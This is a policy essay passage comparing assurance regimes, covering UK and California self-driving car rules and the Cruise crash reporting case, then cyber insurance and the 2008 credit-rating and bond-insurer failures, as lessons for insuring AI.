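Blame is harder to assign when a private owner's car drives itself for only part of a journey. A crash might be the fault of the owner, the carmaker, a software supplier or another motorist, and an injured cyclist could spend years finding out which. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this by making the car's insurer pay the victim first.

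Suppose an insured car is driving itself when it hits a cyclist and causes £300,000 of harm. The cyclist must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer owes the £300,000, less a deduction if the cyclist was partly to blame. It can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist under ordinary law. If another motorist was 40% responsible, the insurer can recover £120,000 from them, and if a faulty sensor caused the rest, it can sue the sensor's maker.

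The person in the driver's seat can claim too, whereas an ordinary motor policy doesn't compensate drivers for injuries they cause to themselves. But the insurer can refuse to compensate owners who are injured because they made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

Someone still has to work out what went wrong, but that is now the job of an insurer, which can hire engineers and may see the same fault in dozens of claims. The manufacturer pays only if the insurer can make a case against it. If the insurer can't, it absorbs the loss and may charge more to cover that model. The manufacturer would then face some pressure from its customers, as in Shavell's argument about dangerous products, but less than if it paid for the harm itself.

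The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) adds checks before and after a crash. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver in the Waymo studies, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government can impose civil penalties, or suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame, and a company that withholds safety information can face criminal charges.

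Most of this is not yet in operation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the 2024 Act to come fully into force from late 2027. The rules on permits for passenger services took effect early, on 15 May 2026, so that companies could start commercial pilots before the rest of the law was ready (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). Waymo plans to operate in London and has announced a partnership with the insurer Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims there. The pay-first rule has hardly any record yet, so nobody knows how often insurers will recover money from manufacturers.

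### California starts with a permit

California relies mainly on permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under rules announced in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), a company with ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

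The mileage is a weak test by itself. At the human rate of 3.26 property-damage claims per million miles, an ordinary driver would have about an 85% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a claim. So the DMV has to rely much more on the safety case and on what it learns once the cars are in service.

A company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The DMV accepts an insurance policy, a bond or proof of self-insurance, where the company pays claims from its own money. Self-insurance makes sense for a company as rich as Alphabet, but it means that no outside insurer has money at stake or a reason to inspect the cars. California also has no equivalent of the British pay-first rule, so victims have to settle with the company or sue it.

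### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held California permits for driverless taxis in 2023. Like Waymo, it had published encouraging safety statistics. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Cruise compared the crash rate over its first million driverless miles with the rate for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

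On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. At a video meeting the morning after the accident, Cruise employees summarised what had happened without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover events after the crash but also left out the dragging.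 Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day but did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another report filed ten days after the accident.

The first penalty came on October 24, 22 days after the accident, when the state DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Within days, Cruise had stopped driverless service nationwide.

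Liability was slower. Press reports in 2024 said that Cruise had settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, more than the $5 million California requires companies to have available. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million that September, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and to report to prosecutors on its safety compliance for three years.

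Losing the permits cost Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and the company then cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors blamed competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was not the only reason. But Cruise had been competing with Waymo for paying passengers until the DMV took its cars off the road.

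Assurance failed because the regulators had to rely on the company they were checking to tell them what had happened. The damage was limited because a video existed and the DMV could stop the cars without first winning a lawsuit. Insurance played no visible part, and nobody could have told from Cruise's crash statistics how honestly it would report an accident.

### Dangerous driving that produces no claims

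California's DMV used its permit powers again in November 2026, when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June to fix the same kind of mistake. The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt on Highway 101, so the incident would probably not have appeared in any claims data.

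Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out freeways, so its excellent record on city streets provided little evidence about this problem. Insurers face the same difficulty whenever a company takes its cars somewhere new, because past claims may not predict the risk there well.

Waymo's cars have also been passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix, and that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed. A car can pass many school buses before it hits a child, so a regulator that waited for claims would act too late. California has begun to collect such warnings more systematically. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send a company a formal notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The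 company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

### Why claims work for crashes but not for catastrophes

Claims are a useful measure of driverless taxis' safety mainly because minor crashes are common. Waymo's fleet drove about half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026. If it had driven no more safely than people do, it would have caused more than one property-damage claim a day, and an insurer would have noticed within weeks.

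Crashes are also easy to attribute, because each happens at a known place and time and the car's sensors record it. A single crash rarely causes more than a few million dollars of harm. Insurers can compare automated vehicles with a century of human driving, but they have hardly any loss data for most other uses of AI.

Claims are already less useful for measuring the risk of death, because fatal crashes are rare. Roughly 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive about 225 million miles before its death rate could be called lower with 95% confidence. Waymo passed this distance only in 2026.

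They are weaker still for faults that affect every car at once. Waymo's 271 million miles are a large sample of junctions, cyclists and lane changes, but they all come from one fleet running closely related software over about six years. If a bad update had a 5% chance each year of making the whole fleet dangerous, the fleet would still have about a 74% chance of going six years without one. A milder version seems to have happened in Wuhan, China. Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in the US, China, and Europe* says a software update reportedly caused a widespread robotaxi outage there.

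Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026), so one fault could soon affect about five times as many vehicles as it could now. Even then, the damage would have a rough limit. If every car did $1 million of harm on the same day, the total would be $20 billion, which Alphabet could pay. There is no such limit on the damage from a frontier model that thousands of businesses use, or that someone uses to attack them.

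## Cyber insurance: what happened when insurers were expected to improve security

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after hackers steal its data or disrupt its computers. It is probably the closest precedent for insuring AI, because both involve fast-changing software that thousands of companies share. But a company can often keep a cyberattack secret, which is much harder with a car crash.

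American officials once hoped that insurers would make companies more secure. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

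The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little to strengthen security. They expect AI insurance to do similarly little for safety. This record is the sceptics' main evidence.

### Competing to ask fewer questions

Liability created the market for cyber insurance. In 2002 California became the first state to make companies tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and people who found out could sue. Companies bought insurance mainly to cover these lawsuits. A 2015 survey cited by Schwarcz and Wolff found that the average legal cost of a breach was $1.07 million, slightly more than the cost of detecting and investigating it.

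The first cyber insurers had no past claims to learn from. An AIG executive later called the company's early risk model "a complete guess", according to Communications of the ACM's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*. AIG still made money because it paid out only about 10% of the $100 million in cover it reportedly sold. Such profits attracted insurers who knew less about computers. Many copied competitors' price lists, and prices fell in real terms between 2008 and 2018.

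Insurers judged applicants mostly by questionnaire. They typically asked whether a company had a firewall, but not whether it was configured properly. One practitioner described filling in the forms as "how to lie the least". If an underwriter became suspicious, the broker arranging the policy could find another insurer that asked fewer questions. Even insurers that knew which protections mattered couldn't insist on them without losing customers.

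Most policies also brought in too little money to pay for an engineer to inspect the customer's network properly. American companies paid $2.75 billion for about 4 million cyber policies in 2020, an average of less than $700 each, though that average combines large corporations with very small businesses.

Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this pricing leads companies to expect the same premium whatever they spend on security. It resembles the flat price in the opening example, where a firm paid for its precautions and got none of the savings. Companies still have some incentive to invest in security, because a breached company loses customers and working time that insurance may not cover.

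Insurers also lacked the data to set better prices. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and hackers changed their methods as defences improved. Insurers didn't share claims records with one another because they saw the records as a competitive advantage.

### Paying ransoms

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far faster than insurers had expected. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites one professional negotiator whose average payment per case rose from $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. Critics accuse insurers of driving up ransoms by paying too readily. Insurers reply that paying saved some customers from going out of business.

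The best data on this come from 481 ransomware attacks on organisations, recorded by Dutch police and an incident response company between 2019 and 2022. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who did pay paid up to 2.8 times as much, according to the University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*. Insured companies may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, so insurance may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains any of it, insurance gives criminals more money to attack others, including companies the insurer doesn't cover.

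Backups had a clearer benefit. Meurs and colleagues found that victims who could fully restore their files were much less likely to pay the ransom. An insurer that checked its customers' backups could therefore reduce its losses and the criminals' income, but it can't tell from a questionnaire whether a backup will work.

### Investigations that leave no report

An insurer could learn a lot from the technical investigation after a breach. But the findings could also help people sue the breached company, and the insurer would often have to pay for that lawsuit too. Insurers therefore encouraged customers to call a lawyer first.

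American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and much of the material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical investigators, the company can argue that these protections cover their findings. That argument became less certain to succeed in 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. Many lawyers responded by asking investigators not to write reports.

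For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who prepare for or respond to cyberattacks, including 23 lawyers. None of the lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. Investigators were less likely to write a report if the victim's security had been poor.

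Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine repairs and the company makes only three, victims of a later breach can use the list as evidence of negligence. The threat of a lawsuit is meant to encourage the company to make all nine, but it also gives lawyers a reason to avoid a written list. Lawyers could pass on the advice by phone, but investigators said it often became garbled. Without a report, engineers also found it harder to persuade managers to pay for better security.

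Insurers "virtually never" received written findings. One broker said lawyers would show insurers slides but not let them photograph the screen. Insurers accepted this partly because disclosure might increase their legal bills and partly because they feared losing customers. Some wouldn't have known what to do with a technical report. One underwriter redesigned the company's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020, but admitted that the new approach was "not from real data".

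Insurers did have power over the firms that responded to breaches. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* found that insurers chose these firms, agreed prices in advance and withheld future work from those that performed badly. Four law firms had most of the relationships with insurers. Insurers could have made written findings a condition of breach work, but they mostly used their power to control costs and the quality of service.

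Fear of lawsuits also weakened assurance before a breach. Some lawyers toned down security assessments that might look bad in court, and one told assessors to leave an alarming report as a draft. But most interviewees doubted that companies skipped assessments altogether for this reason.

Interviews can't show how common these practices are across the industry. But the lawyers had little reason to invent a habit that makes them look bad, and investigators and insurers described it from their own experience. The habit also seems unwise. Communications of the ACM cites research that only about 1% of cyber incidents lead to a lawsuit, so in many cases companies gave up useful knowledge to protect themselves from lawsuits that were never filed.

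Nuclear power has secrecy too, but INPO gives its inspection reports to the plant and its insurer. In cybersecurity, lawyers often kept findings from the insurer and sometimes from the engineers who had to fix the problem. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, but also require breached companies to disclose a standard set of facts. *Cyber Incident Response 10 Lessons Learned from Thousands of Breaches*, legal advice published on Mondaq in June 2026, still suggests hiring investigators through a lawyer to help keep their work privileged.

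### A wrong answer on the form

Security specialist Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggests that competition leads insurers to check a customer's answers only after a claim. Checking afterwards could still encourage honesty if customers expected to lose their cover for lying. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models a company that can misstate its security and an insurer that can investigate a claim and refuse to pay.

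In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. It stated that administrators needed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity as well as a password) to access its systems. Ransomware hit the company that May. After investigating, Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, alleging that only the firewall had this protection (Travelers v. International Control Services). The manufacturer soon agreed to the cancellation, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

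Travelers avoided the claim, but it had sold the policy without finding the problem. If Travelers had checked before the attack, the manufacturer could have fixed its security or at least known that it had no cover. Cancellation can also hurt outsiders, because when a company that can't afford to pay damages loses its liability insurance after causing harm, its victims lose their best chance of being paid.

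The threat of cancellation may also be fairly weak. In a survey of 5,600 IT professionals cited in Communications of the ACM, insurers paid at least some of the costs in 98% of incidents, which suggests that few companies expect an insurer to refuse to pay. The survey doesn't show how often insurers paid companies that had misstated their security, or how much of each loss they covered.

### Merck and the attack that hit many companies at once

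In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion.

Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to computer data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike action. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and in 2023 an appeals court held that the exclusion did not apply to this attack on a company outside any military conflict. The insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

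Some insurers were providing silent cover for cyberattacks, meaning that their ordinary policies neither named nor clearly excluded the risk, so they had not priced it. The insurers had written their war exclusion with conventional wars in mind and were still using the same wording when a cyberattack could shut down factories in several countries.

Trout reads NotPetya more favourably, as a sign that American cyber insurers had priced major attacks successfully. The attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet these insurers spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims and related costs in 2017. This is weak evidence that they were ready for NotPetya, because they paid for so little of it. American cyber premiums totalled only $2.75 billion even in 2020, when many more companies had cover, and 32.4% of that is about $900 million. Most of the $3 billion must therefore have fallen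 on other kinds of policy, such as Merck's, or on insurers abroad.

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that if Zurich had insured even a handful of the large companies NotPetya disrupted, it could have faced catastrophic losses. Reinsurers face the same risk on a larger scale, because they cover many insurers whose customers may use the same software. Trout cites an estimate that a cyber catastrophe expected about once in 250 years would cost American insurers $30 billion. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) values the entire American cyber insurance business at $16.6 billion, just over half that amount.

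Insurers have responded by limiting how much cyber cover they sell, and many now exclude attacks by states or on critical infrastructure. Some are seeking similar exclusions for AI. These restrictions help insurers stay solvent, but also give them less reason to prepare their customers for the attacks that could do the most damage. Insurers have asked the government for a backstop, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear which attacks it would cover or what insurers would have to do in return.

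### What insurers did after losing money

Ransomware eventually forced insurers to become stricter. Claims had made cyber insurance unprofitable for three of the four largest American cyber insurers, and by the end of 2021 some premiums were more than doubling in a year. Insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects suspicious activity on individual computers. Some careless insurers left the market, so customers who disliked the new requirements had fewer alternatives.

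Replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers now agree on some basic protections, and that many continuously scan their customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual form. Scanning a company's public-facing servers costs the customer almost nothing, so competition discourages scans much less than it discourages inspections.

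Some evidence suggests that scanning helps. One insurer reported that it led to a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, while ransomware was spreading. But the figure came from the company selling the service, and part of the drop may reflect changes in its customers or in the criminals' targets. Cyber insurance has no equivalent of the comparison between Michigan's fuel tanks and those of neighbouring states. The Dutch data don't provide one, because they include only organisations that had already suffered an attack. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the evidence that insurers improve their customers' security as quite limited.

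It is also hard to know how much credit insurers deserve for better passwords and logins. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, but companies had their own reasons to adopt it as ransoms rose. Requiring it also does not guarantee protection, because a company may turn it on for most employees and forget a few old accounts, which a scan from outside may not find.

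Trout and the sceptics disagree partly about what counts as success. Trout points out that cyber insurance has usually been profitable, and blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when millions of people suddenly began working from home. This can't be the whole explanation, since Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected rise in claims to 2019. In any case, an insurer can profit by charging enough in total, without knowing which customers are careful. Trout accepts this, but argues that even crude prices can discourage excessive risk if larger operations pay more.

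Cyber insurance premiums seem unlikely to make most companies do less business. A supermarket won't sell less food because its premium depends on revenue. Premiums are more likely to limit risky activity in AI if insurers charge by how widely a company deploys a risky system, because the company could respond by deploying it more slowly.

The two sides disagree less about secrecy. Trout agrees that lawyers have kept companies from learning about their own failures, and says the only real remedy is for governments to require more disclosure and assign liability more clearly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also want mandatory reporting, partly because it would give insurers better data. In 2022, two decades after California's breach law, Congress passed a law requiring reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

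### Which problems would AI insurers inherit?

Cyber insurers eventually persuaded or forced many customers to adopt basic protections, but they were much worse at identifying which companies were safe. Whether AI insurers would do better depends on whom they insure.

In much of the cyber market, policies were too small to cover the cost of inspections, and the same would probably be true for ordinary businesses that use AI. But frontier developers could each pay a premium large enough to fund months of expert work, as nuclear operators do. The developers would still have to give those experts access, and the experts would have to know what to look for.

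Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone knows how to secure AI systems well enough for insurers to set sensible requirements. They cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked proper access controls. But this suggests that many businesses lack protections that an insurer could easily require. Schwarcz and Wolff's case is stronger for failures inside the model itself, where developers disagree about which safeguards work. Trout replies that insurers can at least test AI systems directly and cheaply, while nobody can test a working nuclear reactor to find out what would cause a meltdown.

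Cyber insurers also faced criminals who adapted to every new defence. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that many AI harms will be accidents and so should be easier to predict, but they expect the technology to change too quickly for past claims to help much.

Accidents can still hit thousands of customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, causing insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Insurers had been telling customers to install this general kind of software. A requirement that makes each company safer can therefore make losses more correlated if many companies meet it with the same product. An AI insurer could create the same problem by requiring every customer to use the same safety filter.

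Insurers learned quickly from ransomware because it produced frequent, expensive claims. AI insurers may learn the same way from chatbots that give customers wrong prices or agents that send money to the wrong account. But they can't count on learning this way about a catastrophic failure at a frontier developer, just as insurers can't for nuclear meltdowns.

An AI developer that expects lawsuits has the same reason as a hacked company to keep its investigations legally privileged and unwritten. An insurer could make sharing written incident findings a condition of coverage. A few cyber insurers have tried something similar, but only after a breach, by withholding payment until they saw the report. Without a legal requirement to share findings, a developer could still choose an insurer that didn't require them.

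## Credit ratings and bond insurance in 2008: how one failed check spread

NotPetya hit many companies at once, but insurers could afford the claims. In 2008, some of the largest insurers in the United States faced losses they could not cover. They had guaranteed mortgage securities that rating agencies considered almost riskless. When house prices fell across the country, these insurers lost their good ratings, which damaged thousands of bonds unrelated to housing.

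### How risky mortgages became top-rated bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a bond made from a pool of thousands of home loans, and homeowners' monthly payments go to the investors who buy it. Banks divided these bonds into slices. The lowest slice took the first losses in return for higher interest, and the top slice lost money only after the slices below it had lost everything. Banks also pooled slices of many mortgage bonds and divided that pool into new slices, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO).

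Most investors could not examine thousands of loans, so they relied on credit ratings, which grade how likely a debt is to be repaid. The top grade is triple-A. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), notes that by some accounts Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings. Federal rules made high ratings more valuable by allowing some institutions to buy only highly rated securities.

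A CDO's rating depended on whether the agencies expected mortgages to fail separately or together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, which would wipe out the middle slice of a mortgage bond. A bank pools the middle slices of 100 such bonds into a CDO, whose top slice loses money only if more than 30 of them fail. If each bond's borrowers live in a different region and regional slumps are independent, the top slice has less than a one in 100 million chance of losing money. But if slumps are always national, all 100 fail together, so the top slice has a 10% chance of losing everything. The individual mortgage bonds are equally risky in both cases, but only the first CDO's top slice deserves a triple-A rating.

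Real CDOs were much closer to the second case. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, says successful loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

### Who paid for the ratings

Investors originally paid for ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers of the securities instead, as explained in a 2023 *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* by a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. A bank could therefore ask several agencies how they would rate a new CDO and hire the most generous one, a practice known as rating shopping.

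The best evidence that this inflated ratings comes from the Senate subcommittee, which reviewed hundreds of thousands of subpoenaed documents from Moody's and S&P. It blamed the inaccurate ratings partly on the agencies' drive for market share and on pressure from investment banks. After the crash, one Moody's managing director wrote that the agency's errors made it look incompetent, or "like we sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a little of both. SEC staff and a presidential working group also investigated and reached similar conclusions about conflicts of interest.

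It is harder to say how much lower the ratings would have been if investors had paid. The subcommittee also blamed poor models and a lack of resources, which could have produced bad ratings whoever paid. Investors also had reasons to welcome generous ratings. Banks and insurance companies could hold less capital against a highly rated security, and a risky security with a high rating paid them more interest than a safe one.

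### Insurers that lent out their good names

Bond insurers started out guaranteeing the bonds of towns and other local governments. If a town stopped paying, the insurer would make the payments on schedule. The town was really buying the insurer's triple-A rating, which replaced its own lower rating and let it borrow more cheaply.

Towns rarely default, so bond insurers could guarantee very large sums with little money. In 2006 the industry collected $3.2 billion in premiums and guaranteed $2.3 trillion of bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008). That is about $1.40 in premiums that year for every $1,000 guaranteed. Issuers usually paid once, when they sold the bond, so this figure is not the price of a guarantee, but it shows how few defaults the industry could afford. From the 1990s, insurers also guaranteed securities backed by mortgages and other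 loans, and these securities made up about a quarter of their business by the time of the crisis.

AIG, a much larger insurance group, sold similar protection through credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a bond defaults. A swap can do the same job as an insurance policy, but state insurance departments did not regulate swaps, and no general rule required sellers to hold capital to back their promises. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt at the end of 2007. The swaps that ruined it covered $78 billion of CDOs, many of them backed partly by mortgages.

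Guarantors thought they needed to set aside very little for a slice they expected never to fail. According to the Lowy Institute, Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that sold the swaps, said in August 2007 that it was hard to imagine a realistic scenario of AIG "losing one dollar" on them.

### From one downgrade to the next

In mid-2007 Moody's and S&P started downgrading mortgage securities and CDOs, first by the hundreds and then by the thousands. Some investors had rules that required them to sell securities whose ratings fell too low, and those sales pushed prices down further.

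The bond insurers were next. On February 14, 2008, New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, told a House hearing in his *Testimony of the New York State Insurance Department* that losing a triple-A rating "essentially cripples" a bond insurer, because it can no longer sell new policies. He saw no evidence yet that the insurers would be unable to pay claims. During the hearing, Moody's cut the rating of FGIC, one of the four largest bond insurers, by six levels.

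S&P downgraded the two biggest bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, on June 5, and Moody's followed two weeks later. The two insurers had together guaranteed nearly $1.2 trillion, according to Risk.net's *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade*. The Bond Buyer's *Ambac, MBIA Lose Their Moody's Triple-As* reports that Moody's gave MBIA a lower rating than it thought MBIA's capital could support. Moody's justified downgrading Ambac partly by citing the insurer's poor prospects of selling new policies. Those prospects were presumably poor because customers expected a downgrade, so that expectation helped cause the downgrade.

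When an insurer's rating fell, the ratings of the bonds it had guaranteed fell too, unless the issuer's own finances justified a higher rating. According to the crisis commission's staff, banks that held the bonds then needed more capital, and money market funds, which may hold only highly rated assets, had to sell. Investors could therefore sell off a town's bonds even though the town was as able to pay as before. S&P later cut Ambac's rating to far below investment grade, which left almost 26,000 municipal bonds in "credit limbo", according to The Bond Buyer.

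AIG's contracts made a downgrade even more dangerous. Most of its swaps required it to hand over collateral, usually cash, if the CDOs lost more than a certain amount of value, and many lowered that threshold if AIG's own rating fell. As long as AIG kept a double-A rating, for example, Goldman Sachs could demand collateral only after its CDOs had lost 4% of their value. On September 15, 2008, all three agencies cut AIG's rating below double-A.

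| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded, $ billions | Collateral paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Demands rose by $8.6 billion over one weekend. The French bank Société Générale more than doubled its demand, from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion.

AIG had also lent out bonds that belonged to its life insurance companies and invested much of the cash it received in return in mortgage-related securities. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash at short notice, and on September 15 AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson put its losses for 2008 at about $21 billion from this lending and $28.6 billion from the swaps. Eight of AIG's 11 largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative regulatory capital if the government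 had not stepped in.

The Federal Reserve rescued AIG on September 16, and the government aid available to it eventually reached $182.3 billion. AIG still owed six banks $10 billion in collateral. Each bank's share was between 1% and 8% of its equity (its assets minus its debts), so this shortfall alone would not have bankrupted any of them. But banks hold many dollars of assets for each dollar of equity. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the six would have had to sell about $312 billion of assets to restore their previous ratio of assets to equity, when buyers were already scarce.

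Several of the mortgage securities later suffered permanent losses, so the original ratings were too high. Panic made things worse, but AIG's executives blamed it alone, arguing that the securities were sound and their prices only temporarily low.

### Two checks that failed together

A triple-A CDO with a guarantee seemed to have passed two checks. If each check misses 1% of bad securities, and their errors are unrelated, only one bad security in 10,000 gets past both. If both miss the same securities, the second check adds nothing and one in 100 still gets through.

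AIG had its own model for analysing CDOs, which the Yale finance professor Gary Gorton had designed, as the commission's report notes. But the agencies and the guarantors all badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together, so a second model gave little protection. The guarantee also depended on the guarantor's ability to pay, which investors judged by a rating from the same agencies.

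This history counts against Weil's argument that insurers will judge risk accurately because they pay for their mistakes. AIG, Ambac and MBIA had billions of dollars at stake. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which created many of the CDOs, kept some of the top slices and lost heavily on them. If these companies had known that the ratings were inflated, they would probably have sold more of their holdings, so honest error must explain part of what happened.

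Some people at AIG saw the danger. In late 2005, the unit that sold the swaps decided to stop adding to its housing risk, although it kept the swaps it had already sold and completed deals that were under way. But AIG's securities lending business bought mortgage-related investments faster after 2005. AIG as a whole had a strong incentive to avoid the losses, but one part of the company increased a risk that another part had decided to limit.

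### Why liability did not make the agencies careful

Before the crisis, investors had little chance of successfully suing a rating agency. Ratings were generally considered opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. Accountants and other experts whose work appears in a bond's offering documents can be liable for false statements in it, but an SEC rule exempted the main rating agencies from this liability.

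After the crash, courts began to doubt the free-speech defence. In September 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss investors' claims over ratings that only a select group had received. A California judge ruled similarly in May 2010, reasoning that the agencies had issued such ratings to make money and were not like the financial press. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) notes that these rulings were preliminary and the law remained unsettled. Large payments came much later, when S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017 to settle claims by the federal government and several states.

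Congress tried to make the agencies more directly liable. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law enacted on July 21, 2010, abolished their exemption. An issuer that included a rating in its offering documents then needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert, and an agency that consented could be sued over a misleading rating.

The rating agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. Fitch argued that ratings contain predictions, which nobody can verify as facts. But SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so issuers could not leave the ratings out either. The day after the law was signed, Ford's finance company had to halt a sale of $1.082 billion in bonds backed by car loans, and the public market for new asset-backed securities froze.

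The SEC gave way that same day, telling Ford that for six months it would not act against issuers that left out the ratings. In November it extended this promise until further notice, explaining in *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010) that the rating agencies still refused to consent and that issuers could not otherwise register new offerings. Registration protects investors, so the SEC had a reason to keep the market open. But the Massachusetts Attorney General objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just passed. The promise was still in force in June 2023, when the SEC commissioner suggested reviewing it.

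Accountants face expert liability and still audit companies, so the agencies might eventually have accepted it in return for higher fees. The SEC gave way before issuers or agencies had much time to adapt, so it never found out. The agencies were in a strong position because three firms dominated the market and issuers couldn't easily sell bonds without their ratings.

### Were the agencies "supervised by no one"?

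CSIS uses this phrase, which is an exaggeration, to argue against Weil's fear that licensed AI verifiers would repeat the agencies' failure. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required agencies that wanted official recognition to register with the SEC. It also let the SEC inspect them, but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The detailed rules took effect only in June 2007, just before the mass downgrades. CSIS is therefore close to the truth about the years when the agencies rated most of the bad securities, but wrong about the crisis itself. SEC staff published their inspection results in July 2008, after MBIA and Ambac had lost their triple-A ratings.

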